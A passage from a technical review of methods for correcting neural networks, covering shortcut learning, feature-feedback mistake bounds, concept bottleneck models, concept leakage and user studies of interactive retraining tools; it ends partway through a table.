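The same rule explains why a correction can make a network worse on some inputs. If two shortcuts point in opposite directions, one may have been cancelling the other's errors, and blocking it leaves those errors in place. Alavi trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Swapping the backgrounds at random during training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. When both shortcuts were blocked, accuracy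 on the worst-performing group reached 98.2%. In a harder test with eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, blocking four of them cut accuracy by about 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

Alavi is the paper's only author and used AI tools to formulate the theorems and draft the proofs, so the mathematics is worth checking independently. The simulations agree closely with the mathematics. The image experiments follow the predicted pattern in most cases, but without the sharp thresholds of the linear theory.

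### Closing the other routes

One remedy is to block every feature that carries the shortcut. This is hard when the person sees only twenty features at a time, and working on one layer may not be enough. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning in image networks is spread across all the layers. Early layers contribute mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and late layers mostly by losing the genuine one. If someone removes the branch from a late layer, there may therefore be little information about the stripes left in that layer for the network to use instead.

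The other remedy is to add data in which the shortcut fails. If the branch is right in 950 of 1,000 photographs, adding 118 in which it is wrong lowers its accuracy to just below the 85% of the stripes. Adding 900 instead lowers it to exactly 50%, which makes the branch useless on its own. If the green background goes with the branch in the new photographs as it did in the old ones, its accuracy also falls to 50%, even though nobody has noticed the background. This is a great advantage over blocking, which works only on cues that someone has identified.

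The advantage depends on how people make the new examples. If an editing program paints out the branch and leaves the green background behind, the background is still 93% right. Edits can also damage the genuine cue. If a program paints over the stripes along with the branch, or swaps in a bird of the other species, and the photograph keeps its old label, training learns from a mistake. Alavi's theory puts the tolerable share of such edits at

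(p − q) ÷ (2p − 1)

where p is the accuracy of the genuine cue. With one unblocked shortcut left, q is that shortcut's accuracy, and with none left it is 0.5. For stripes that are right 85% of the time, the tolerable share is 50% if no shortcut remains, but only 14% if one remains that is right 75% of the time. A person who has found most of the problem has less room for error than one who has found all of it.

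In the watermark experiment, when only the background was blocked, making 5% of the edits bad cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. The theory had predicted a tolerance of 10%. After seeing this result, Alavi lowered the prediction to 3% by accounting for the unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird.

### How many corrections a learner needs

A separate line of theory concerns how many mistakes a learner must make before a teacher has put it right. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), sets out a protocol for studying this. The learner sees an animal, guesses its class and names a similar animal it has seen before. The teacher says nothing if the guess is right, and otherwise gives the correct class and a feature that separates the two animals. For example, if the learner says a seahorse is a mammal because it resembles a horse,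 the teacher replies that it is a fish because it lives in water.

The learner here is a list of rules, not a neural network. Each rule belongs to one remembered animal, and each correction adds one condition to one rule, so the horse's rule becomes "mammal, unless it lives in water". The theory assumes that the teacher has m groups of animals in mind, such as land mammals or bony fish. All members of a group share a class, and a single feature separates any two groups of different classes. The feature must hold for the seahorse's whole group and for none of the horse's. After the correction, then, no animal from the seahorse's group can match the horse's rule again. The learner can correct a rule at most once for each other group, and it keeps at most one rule per group. With the condition that each rule starts from, this gives at most m conditions in each of m rules, and so

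mistakes ≤ m × m = m²

The bound on mistakes does not depend on the number of features. A teacher with ten groups in mind will see at most 100 mistakes, whether there are twenty features or a million. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct models with millions of internal concepts. But the bound grows with the square of the number of groups, so 200 bird species, with one group for each, allow up to 40,000 mistakes. If the teacher uses only k different features for m groups, the bound falls to k × m, which is 6,000 mistakes for 30 features and the same 200 species.

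These are worst cases. When Dasgupta and colleagues ran the method on 101 animals in seven classes, it made 14 mistakes before its rules were right, even though the teacher was a program that picked the separating features at random. But the low count depended on the teacher, which supplied every condition in the rules. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the protocol seems to shift the whole effort of building the model to the user.

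### When the teacher makes mistakes

Some exceptions are real, such as a platypus laying eggs, and others are teacher errors, such as calling a whale a fish. A learner that accepts every exception as correct must add new groups to fit them. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) shows that k exceptions can raise the number of groups from m to as much as m + dk, where d is the number of available features, so the bound on mistakes is no longer independent of the number of features. With ten groups, five exceptions and 1,000 features, there could be 5,010 groups and a bound of about 25 million mistakes.

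Their solution is to wait. The learner adds a condition to a rule only after the teacher has given the same feature against it more than s times, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could produce the same misleading feature. It also deletes rules that attract too many different objections, since an exception probably created them. The bound becomes

mistakes ≤ (m + k) × ((s + 1) × (m − 1) + k + 2)

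With ten groups and five exceptions, this is 375 if at most one exception supports any one wrong feature, and 915 if all five support the same one. Repeated errors raise the total more than scattered ones, which is a worry if experts share a misconception. The same paper proves that no algorithm can improve on the order of m², even with a perfect teacher. Sabato's *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) reduced the effect of exceptions, bringing the total to order m² + mk.

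Dasgupta and Sabato's guarantee is weaker if the teacher errs at a steady rate. Over a long stream of examples, their upper bound on the learner's mistake rate levels off at a value proportional to (σm + ε) × m, where m is the number of groups, ε is the share of exceptions, and σ is the share that supports any one wrong feature. For ten groups, with ε at 1% and σ at 0.1%, the expression comes to 20% before the constants, which make it larger. Because this is an upper bound, the learner may do better.

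Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, drop the assumption about groups. They allow any set of possible teachers, each defined by the labels and features it would give. For each set they define a number d, which equals the smallest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee when the teacher makes no errors. (This d is unrelated to the number of features above.) They also show how much feature feedback can reduce mistakes. Suppose the right label is the value of one of infinitely many yes-or-no features. A learner that gets only labels can keep making mistakes forever, but one that also gets feature feedback makes only one, because the teacher's reply names the feature that determines the label.

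If up to k of the teacher's replies are wrong, a simple method, which starts again from scratch whenever it has made more than d mistakes, guarantees

mistakes ≤ (k + 1) × d + k

For d = 10 and k = 5, that is 65. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that for some sets of teachers no learner can do much better. Each wrong explanation can cause about d further mistakes, whereas in learning from labels the number of extra mistakes per wrong label falls towards one as errors accumulate. Their proof uses teachers whose explanations are uninformative until the learner has collected d of them, so it can't detect a wrong one sooner. Human experts would probably give more informative explanations, and wrong explanations cause fewer mistakes under the original assumption about groups. It is an open question why errors do more harm in some kinds of feedback than in others.

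### What deep networks do differently

The bounds on feature feedback assume that the learner applies each correction exactly and permanently. A network trained by gradient descent applies a correction only approximately, because the penalty competes with the ordinary loss, and later training may undo it. The bounds also assume a rule-based learner, which cannot work around a correction because its rules contain only features that the teacher supplied. A network learns its own features, including ones that nobody has named, and may use those to work around a correction.

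The protocol assumes that teacher and learner mean the same thing by a feature. The learner can look up "lives in water" in a table of animals, but a network has to learn to detect it from pixels and may learn to detect the color blue instead. The learner's explanation is also guaranteed to be accurate, because the animal it names is the one whose rule it applied, while a heatmap or a machine-written label has no such guarantee.

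The most serious mismatch is that under the protocol, as with ordinary labels, the teacher responds only to wrong answers, so a shortcut that produces correct answers goes uncorrected. Someone has to inspect correct answers to find it. The bounds do not include that work or the time an expert needs to find a separating feature, if one exists.

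## Benchmark experiments with simulated corrections

Researchers cannot determine from theory how a deep network will respond to a correction, so they have to measure it. Because experts' time is expensive, many researchers use simulated corrections taken from stored labels.

These experiments usually test a concept bottleneck model. A program runs a test photograph through the model, picks a concept, replaces the model's value for it with the stored label, and recomputes the answer. It then repeats this with other concepts, one at a time. Averaging over all the test photographs gives a curve of accuracy against the number of corrections. The stored labels simulate an expert who is always right and answers instantly.

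These corrections are made at prediction time, but they are also an easy way to check whether training-time correction could help. If giving the task predictor the true value of a concept doesn't improve its answers, then training only the encoder to produce that value won't improve them either.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran this experiment on two tasks. The first was to name the species of bird in a photograph, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

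On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from just over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, an average of roughly 0.05 per correction. The program corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen using separate X-rays, so these two were probably among the most useful to correct.

In the bird photographs, the program corrected related concepts together, so one correction covered all the wing colours, such as red, black and brown. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several group corrections. The program picked groups at random, and most contained no errors. The 112 concepts were divided into 28 groups, and the encoder got about 3.4% of the concepts wrong, or roughly four per photograph.

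The training method affected how much corrections helped. When the researchers trained the encoder and the task predictor separately, the X-ray model did slightly worse than the others without corrections but best with all ten concepts corrected. This makes sense because its task predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. In one jointly trained model whose loss gave the concepts very little weight, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Corrections helped less when the task predictor was a simple weighted sum, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

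They call their bird results optimistic, partly because the program never makes a mistake. The stored labels also give away part of the answer. To clean up noisy annotations, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept values, by majority vote. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, so a correction may describe the species instead of the bird in the photograph. The X-ray labels don't have this problem, since, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out, two knees with the same grade can have different concept values.

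Koh and colleagues also tested whether concept labels can keep a network from relying on a shortcut during training, without any later corrections. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and reassigned the backgrounds at test time. An ordinary network named the wrong species in 62.7% of test photographs, compared with 48.2% for the separately trained bottleneck model. Several species with different backgrounds share a concept like "black wings", so the background is a poorer guide to the concept than to the species.

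### Practising with corrections during training

Concept bottleneck models normally train without corrections, although their users are supposed to correct them later. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, added simulated corrections to the training itself. Their model, IntCEM, builds on a design that represents each concept by a mixture of two lists of numbers instead of a single value:

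concept vector = p × (vector for "present") + (1 − p) × (vector for "absent")

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The network computes both vectors from the photograph, so they can contain details that the concept's name does not cover. Correcting a concept means setting p to 1 or 0. Each training step then works as follows.

1. The program corrects a random selection of concepts from the stored labels, choosing each with a probability of 25%.
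2. It draws a number T, the number of further corrections to make. The maximum varies between two and six over the course of training.
3. A small extra network, called the policy, chooses the next concept to correct. The program inserts the true value, and the policy chooses again until it has made T choices.
4. Gradient descent reduces the errors in the concepts, the errors in the answer, and the gap between the policy's choices and the best available ones.

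The best choice at each point is the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the right answer. Finding it requires knowing the answer, which is available during training. The policy learns to imitate these choices so that it can suggest concepts later, when nobody knows the answer. The part of the loss that concerns the answer is

answer loss = (loss before + 1.1ᵀ × loss after) ÷ (1 + 1.1ᵀ)

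where "before" and "after" refer to the T corrections. With six corrections, 1.1ᵀ is about 1.77, so the answer after correction makes up 64% of the weight. The network is penalised more for a wrong answer when it has had more help.

On the bird photographs and a set of celebrity portraits, correcting about a quarter of the concepts at random improved IntCEM's accuracy by about 10%, a larger gain than in any of the rival models. With enough corrections, IntCEM did better with randomly chosen ones than the older design did with ones chosen using the correct answer. Without corrections, IntCEM named 78.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.0% for the older design, and was about 7 points better on the portraits.

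Simulated corrections change the network's weights during training, which teaches it to use corrections in general. An expert's later corrections are applied only at prediction time and don't change the weights. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that their training makes the model more responsive to any correction, including malicious ones. It presumably also makes the model more responsive to honest mistakes, since the simulated corrections used only true values.

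### Storing corrections for later use

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to make each correction last without retraining the network. When a person corrects a photograph, the software stores the correction along with the photograph's internal representation just before the encoder's last layer. For each new photograph, it finds the nearest stored representation and applies the matching correction if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise it leaves the model's concepts unchanged. The researchers set the threshold as high as they could without the reused corrections lowering accuracy.

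They compared this memory with a more direct training-time alternative, fine-tuning the model on the examples that had supplied the corrections. Besides the birds, they used pictures of handwritten digits, where the concept was the digit and the task was to say whether it was odd or even.

| Test | Original model | With stored corrections | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered copies of corrected photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
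| Digits, with few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, with misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The bird result is less impressive than it looks because the memory held corrections to the original test photographs, and the new test photographs were copies of these with blurring, noise or changed colours. The result shows that a correction still works when a photograph is altered in these ways, but not that it works for another bird.

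Fine-tuning did far better than the memory on the misleading colours, which are the closest thing to a shortcut in these experiments. The memory raised accuracy from 20.1% to 85.9% on images close enough to a stored mistake, but its overall gain of about 6 points implies that only around a tenth of the images were that close. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it can help with all of them. In this test both methods had access to some examples without the misleading colours, and such data are not always available.

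A memory does have practical advantages over fine-tuning. A user can look through it and delete a wrong correction, which is hard to do once fine-tuning has absorbed the correction into the weights. Adding a correction to the memory also takes little compute, while repeatedly fine-tuning a very large model may be impractical. However, searching the memory could become slow as it grows.

The stored mistakes can also help people decide which images to check. Steinmann and colleagues used them to flag new images that the model had probably misclassified, and compared this with flagging the images on which the model was least confident. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a misclassified image above a correctly classified one. For ordinary bird photographs the methods scored similarly, with 84.8% for stored mistakes and 83.7% for confidence. When the training photographs had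 a coloured patch that revealed the species, stored mistakes scored 85.1% and confidence scored 77.4%. A model that has learned a shortcut may be confident when it is wrong, so asking people to check only its uncertain answers could miss the mistakes that matter most.

### When a true correction does harm

Joint training can let concept values carry extra information to the task predictor. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) calls this leakage and classes it as a form of shortcut learning. Leakage may be why one of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models performed worse when given the true concept values.

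Suppose two species both have striped chests, and no concept on the list tells them apart. A model that used the true concepts could only guess between them. But joint training might lead the encoder to output 0.9 for "striped chest" when it detects the first species and 0.7 when it detects the second, and the task predictor to use 0.8 as the threshold between them. The model can then identify both species. If a person sees that a bird of the second species has a striped chest and raises 0.7 to 1, the model's answer changes from the second species to the first, so an accurate correction has caused an error.

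This example also shows how researchers can detect leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as

leakage = max(0, model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts)

If the two species are equally common and the model is right 95% of the time, its leakage is 45 percentage points. High accuracy can therefore be a warning sign in a model that people are supposed to correct.

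Richer representations leave more room for extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says that designs with a vector for each concept tend to amplify leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in IntCEM than in the models they compared it with. Yet IntCEM benefited most from corrections, probably because a correction in IntCEM swaps one vector computed from the photograph for another, so the extra information can survive, whereas a correction in an ordinary bottleneck model overwrites it.

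*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be benign under two conditions. The representation must contain the useful information that the concept list leaves out, and the information about each listed concept must be in the part that a correction changes. The paper links the first condition to training a model to answer well when every concept has its true value.

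But people rarely correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when only some are corrected. They proved that a model can meet the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes, yet still get arbitrarily worse when someone corrects it. They also trained models on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, and gave each model an extra channel for information outside the list. A program then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

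With no special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198, so on average even a complete set of true corrections did harm. Training the models to do well with all concepts corrected turned this into a small improvement of 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss still rose above its starting level at some point along the way. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a penalty for every step that made things worse:

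penalty = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy before correction. A stage counts as harmful if it causes any increase, however small. The average worst increase was 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it, so the damage was usually slight.

Corrections did more harm when the list left out more of what distinguishes the species. The model then depends more on the extra channel, which stays fixed while the concepts change, so the task predictor receives combinations that may never have occurred in training. This is a serious concern for large models, because a list people can read will cover only a small part of what the model represents.

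### Robots and Sudoku boards

Real photographs make it hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model or the labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and sometimes missing. They therefore generated artificial data, for which they know the rule that links the concepts to the answer.

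One task is to sort pictures of robots into two types by physical features such as foot shape or the presence of knees. An ordinary network without concepts was right 88% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the standard concept bottleneck model before correction and after a corrector handled every concept the model was uncertain about. The three correctors were a program with the true values, a simulated expert that is right about each concept 80% of the time, and a language model given the picture.

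| Source of the concepts | No correction | True values | 80% expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| What annotators would list from examples | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, with machine-made labels | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words ranked by an image-matching program | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

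With the right concepts, true corrections made the model more accurate than the ordinary network. One correction was almost enough to do this, raising accuracy to 91.8%. With the less reliable expert, accuracy peaked at 88.6% after one correction and fell to 86.0% with more. Presumably the later corrections had less to fix and so introduced proportionally more errors.

The second row shows the results when the experts' list is incomplete. The training pictures contained only six of the ten kinds of foot, so annotators would list those six, and 40% of the test robots had an unlisted kind. Even with every listed concept correct, the model was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Three more elaborate designs, which let information bypass the concept list, didn't beat the ordinary network either. One encoded the missing foot shape, but in a form that its task predictor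 could not use.

In the last three rows, where machines had supplied the concepts or their labels, true corrections lowered the model's accuracy. (These rows use a variant of the model built for machine-made labels.) Skirzyński and colleagues traced the drop to leakage by rounding each model's own concept values, so that 0.62, for example, became 1. Rounding adds no information, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the fractions, which any correction removes, whether it is right or wrong.

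The two imperfect correctors, the language model and the simulated expert, were each right about 80% of the time on the concepts in the first two rows, but the expert achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model only 11%. The language model was no better than chance at detecting knees, the concept that most often needed correction. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains swapped too. An expert's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how useful their corrections will be.

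The other task is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. If the encoder gets each concept wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

An error rate of 1% per concept leaves at least one error on 24% of boards, and a rate of 3% does so on 56%. The experiment showed a similar pattern. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of boards with an error rose from a quarter to more than half. Any task that needs many concepts to be right at once will have this problem, and it gets worse as the number of concepts grows.

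Here the model decides the boards on which its confidence is high and passes the others to a person, who checks individual concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured the work saved as the share of boards the model could decide after these checks, while meeting a 99% accuracy requirement, minus the share of concepts checked. On clear images the standard model saved 79.8% of the work without any checks, 81.9% with up to three checks per deferred board and 74.5% with all 27. The last figure varied a lot between runs, but checking every concept can add more work than it saves, because many boards remained undecided afterwards.

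### Correcting a caption with the answer in hand

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replaced the list of concepts with ordinary sentences. A model that can process both images and text writes several captions for each picture, and a program deletes the names of classes and broader categories. A second model classifies the picture from the captions alone, and its training can't influence how the first model writes them. Cagliyan and colleagues therefore describe the design as free of leakage. But the captions can still mention a branch or a patch of sky, so the design does not rule out shortcuts.

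This approach looks promising for tasks with many classes because nobody has to specify the concepts in advance. It reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 76.9% on the 200 bird species. To find which phrases mattered for each class, the researchers deleted phrases from the captions of correctly classified training pictures and recorded how much the score for the correct class fell. They then grouped similar phrases and ranked the groups.

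The experiments tested corrections on the 20 classes the model most often got wrong in each of three image collections. For each test picture, a program added the top-ranked phrase of the true class to the captions, and the model classified the picture again.

| Collection | Before | After | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 points |
| Everyday objects and animals | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 points |
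| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 points |

Cagliyan and colleagues call this "human intervention", but no person took part, and the program needed the correct class to choose the phrase. A person who already knew the class would have no reason to edit the caption. The phrase might also be wrong for a particular picture, because the program chose it for the class as a whole. If most birds of a species have a red crown, the program could add "red crown" to the caption of a photograph taken from below, in which the crown is hidden.

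The result is also somewhat circular. The phrases ranked highest because removing them lowered the score for their class, so it is not very surprising that adding them raised it. The gains do show that the classifier responds predictably to its captions, which some of the leaky models did not. But they don't measure how often someone who looked only at the picture would supply a helpful phrase. It would also be useful to add the top phrase of a wrong class and count how many right answers become wrong. Even with the hint, the model still got 44.5% of the birds in this test wrong.

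### What a perfect corrector leaves out

Corrections from stored labels are most informative when they don't help. If a model that uses the annotators' list of robot parts still performs worse than an ordinary network after a program has corrected every concept, more careful experts won't close the gap, and the list has to change. If performance does rise as concepts are corrected, the curve gives a rough upper limit on what experts could achieve by correcting the same concepts in the same order.

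The limit is only approximate because leakage can cause exceptions. In one of the more elaborate robot models, with concepts written by a language model, true corrections to all uncertain concepts left accuracy at 68.7%. Less accurate corrections worked better, with those from the 80% expert bringing accuracy to 70.8% and those from the language model to 74.6%.

A simulated expert who errs at random also differs from a real one, whose mistakes probably cluster on the concepts that are hard to see. The network may get those same concepts wrong. Stored labels usually don't show where experts disagree, either. The majority vote for the birds removed disagreement before the experiment began, and most of the concept values for the X-rays came from a single radiologist.

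Finally, the curves show the number of corrections but not how long they take. In Steinmann and colleagues' experiments, correcting ten of the 28 groups of bird concepts in each photograph flagged as a mistake gave about 60% of the possible improvement. Doing this for all of the roughly 5,900 test photographs would take about 59,000 answers. Online workers in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study needed about two seconds per concept when they had eight to judge. At that speed, the answers would take about 33 hours.

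## User studies in which people correct a network between training rounds

Stored labels can simulate a person who is always right, but they can't show what people do when they have to decide for themselves what is wrong with a half-trained network. Geissler and colleagues tested this with HILL, the tool in which people rearrange a map of the latent space. In older experiments, some with better controls, people redrew heatmaps or switched off features.

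### Dragging clusters in HILL

HILL followed an earlier plan from the same research centre. In *Strategies and Challenges of Efficient White-Box Training for Human Activity Recognition*, Geißler, Zhou and Lukowicz (2024) proposed an "ML Endoscope" for watching a network's internal representations form during training. They were interested in wearable sensors because people looking at the raw signal can rarely tell why a network mistook one activity for another. They argued that a network performs better when its intermediate layers separate the classes clearly, and they wanted people to move stray points back to their clusters. They planned to test the idea with domain experts and to have a language model explain the charts.

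HILL kept the map, on which each dot is an input that people can drag. A dot's colour shows its true class, and a black border marks an input the network got wrong. Dragging the cross at the centre of a class moves the whole class. The software freezes the projection after the first epoch.

The software then summarises the new arrangement in three kinds of measurement: where the centre of each class lies, how widely the class spreads around it, and how far apart the classes are. A "human term" in the loss pushes the network towards the person's values. In outline, training minimises

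loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × human term + λ × |1 − scale|

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classification. Geissler and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives it the same weight as the person's arrangement. The last term, with λ at 0.1, keeps the network from stretching or shrinking its representations overall. The approach comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large trained one. Here the network learns from the person's arrangement instead.

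These measurements describe whole classes, so a single dot has little influence. If a class has 100 dots and the person drags one ten units, the centre of the class moves by a tenth of a unit. Dragging the cross the same distance has a hundred times the effect. A person can therefore do much more to correct how the network relates classes to each other than how it represents one odd photograph.

The 14 participants rated their experience with machine learning at 53 out of 100 on average, with wide variation. Each worked on two tasks in random order. One used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as airplanes and birds, and the other used PAMAP2, a set of wearable-sensor recordings. To save time, the researchers trained both networks for 25 epochs beforehand. Participants then rearranged the map four times, five epochs apart, and saw the network's new accuracy after each round.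 They received a short introduction to the tool but no advice on strategy. The session took at most an hour.

The best run on the photographs reached 87.3% accuracy, 1.6 points above a network trained in the ordinary way. The best run on the sensor data reached 75%, a gain of 2.2 points. The worst run in each task also beat ordinary training. Most of the improvement came after the first intervention.

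### Whether people's judgement produced the gain

The figures for the best of 14 runs overstate what a typical participant achieved. But something about the HILL runs probably did help, because luck alone is a poor explanation for the results. If the baseline was a single run that differed from the 14 others only by chance, it had a 1 in 15 chance of finishing last in a given task and a 1 in 225 chance of finishing last in both.

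The gain in the HILL runs need not have come from human judgement, because those runs had extra terms in the loss that the baseline lacked. Most participants pulled stray dots towards the centre of their class, and a program could do the same, since it already has the class of every dot. It could, for instance, shrink every cluster by a fifth and move the centres a fifth further apart. Geissler and colleagues report no run in which software set the targets automatically or at random, so it is unknown how much of the gain would remain without a person.

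The participants' strategies also make it doubtful that the benefit came from people's knowledge of how classes relate. Many participants moved classes further apart, sometimes because the classes, such as airplanes and birds, were easily confused. Others moved similar classes closer together, with animals on one side and vehicles on the other. Some left tidy clusters alone, and a few reversed their strategy after a disappointing score. If knowledge of the classes had produced the benefit, opposite arrangements should have had clearly different effects, but every run beat the baseline. The worst sensor run came from someone who changed strategy between rounds, but one run is weak evidence that consistency matters.

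The researchers reported accuracy on the same validation data they used to show participants their scores, so a participant whose score fell could try the opposite arrangement in the next round. With only four rounds, this probably inflated the results only slightly, but a separate test set would have avoided the problem.

Participants were unsure how much influence they had. One thought that the interventions had helped somewhat in the first task but not in the second. Another found the tool easy to use but concluded from the results that they must be doing something wrong. Participants gave the tool a good usability score, 72 out of 100, and reported a low workload. Their ratings of whether it had helped them find a good model or understand the model's weaknesses varied with whether their strategy had worked. People in this position are probably judging the model's score rather than its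 internal representation.

Geissler and colleagues warn that participants sometimes imposed their own ideas about the data instead of improving the network's generalisation. They want human input to guide training without dictating it, and suggest that future systems learn which interventions are worth following. Participants gave the statement that the system had biased them a low rating of 23 out of 100, but this rating does not measure how they influenced the network. Validation accuracy cannot show whether their ideas harmed generalisation if the validation data reflect the same assumptions.

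Neither task tested expert knowledge. Anyone can tell an airplane from a bird, and the labels already contain that information. An expert in human movement might have known which activities should look alike in the sensor data, but the researchers did not recruit any.

### Earlier maps, and one archaeologist

Wei, Xie and colleagues had already retrained a network by having people move points on a 2D map, in *Fine-tuning Deep Neural Networks by Interactively Refining the 2D Latent Space* (2022). They used hand-drawn sketches in nine classes that people can easily tell apart but networks confuse, such as clocks and apples. They added a branch to the network that predicts each sketch's position on the map, and trained it to match the positions people chose. Moving between 1 and 30 points raised accuracy from 86.33% to 86.48% in one case and 86.36% in another. With 500 test sketches per class,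 these gains amount to about seven and one more correct answers, respectively. Four users tried the interface and found it convenient.

The same group later described the effect of this method as not significant and built *SpaceEditing*, which acts on the internal representation directly. For every image that the user moves, the loss includes

max(0, ‖m − P‖² − ‖m − N‖² + δ)

Here m is the image's internal representation. P is a weighted combination of the images with the same label that lie nearest to its new position on the map, and N is a similar combination of images with other labels near its old position. The loss falls to zero once the squared distance from m to P is smaller than the squared distance from m to N by at least a margin δ. If δ is 1 and the squared distances to P and N are 4 and 2, the loss is 3. If training swaps the two distances, the loss is 0.

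Unlike HILL, this loss can use a judgement about a single image, because the image's new position determines which neighbours it should resemble. In one case study, an archaeologist with seven years of study worked on 800 photographs of Chinese bronzes from four periods. He expected the network to confuse late Shang with early Western Zhou pieces, and the map showed that it did. He grouped the typical pieces within each period by features such as shape, then placed the unusual ones next to those they resembled. After retraining, the periods had sharp boundaries and appeared on the map in chronological order.

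Period labels do not contain this kind of knowledge, which makes this the most interesting case among the map studies. But the method limits what an expert can express. The labels determine which images count towards P, so an archaeologist who believed that a bronze was misdated could not overrule its label. If he placed a transitional piece between two periods, as he said the map allowed, the loss would still pull it towards the period on its label.

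A deep-learning researcher sorted photographs of household waste, and six graduate students worked on photographs of heads facing in four directions. The researcher's first attempt had little effect, perhaps because he moved too few images, but accuracy rose after a second and third round. *SpaceEditing* reports the improvement on all three collections as curves and compares it with retraining without edits. As with HILL, the comparison does not include an automatic version of the new loss. The interface also highlights wrongly classified images and draws a line from an image towards the cluster of its true class, so a user could follow the lines without knowing anything about bronzes.

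### Correcting heatmaps during and after training

In 2023, Serrano e Silva, Cruz and colleagues had people correct heatmaps instead of maps at the end of an epoch, in *Interpretability-Guided Human Feedback During Neural Network Training*. The software selected the images the network was most uncertain about and drew squares around the most influential regions. The user clicked on squares the network should ignore, and further training applied a penalty like Ross and colleagues' to those pixels.

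The networks first trained for 10 epochs without feedback, because before then their predictions were equally uncertain for nearly all images. They then trained for 10 epochs with feedback and 10 without. A comparison network received the same small share of the training data and the same 20 extra epochs.

| Medical images | Share of data used | Accuracy without feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
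|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 10% | 85.91% | 83.87% |
| Retinas | 10% | 78.41% | 81.14% |
| Cervix | 0.5% | 92.52% | 92.58% |

With feedback, the lowest loss reached during training improved on all three collections, but accuracy rose clearly on only one and fell on another. Training on all the skin and retina images without feedback gave higher accuracy (88.59% and 85.11%) than training on the small samples with feedback. When the researchers trained on half of the cervix images, feedback made no real difference.

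Serrano e Silva and colleagues do not report recruiting participants and, judging from the difficulties they describe, probably gave the feedback themselves. They found it hard to tell which features of a skin lesion the network should ignore, and say that a domain expert would help. Some retina photographs were too dark to judge, and in at least one case the network's answer seemed more plausible than the label. Selecting only uncertain images can also miss a network's confident mistakes, as Steinmann and colleagues' simulated experiments suggested.

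In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022), Gao, Sun and colleagues had an annotator check a network's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. The network learned to label the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, and its heatmaps often highlighted bicycles, horses or tennis rackets. The annotator judged whether each of 750 heatmaps highlighted enough detail to make the decision, and whether it highlighted anything irrelevant. For the 295 photographs with a wrong answer or an unreasonable heatmap, the annotator drew the areas the network should have used. Their method, GRADIA, then fine-tuned the network to reduce both its errors and the difference between its heatmaps and the drawings.

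The researchers compared four versions of the network on 750 new photographs. Three people judged each heatmap, with the majority deciding.

| Drawings used in fine-tuning | Accuracy | Heatmaps judged reasonable |
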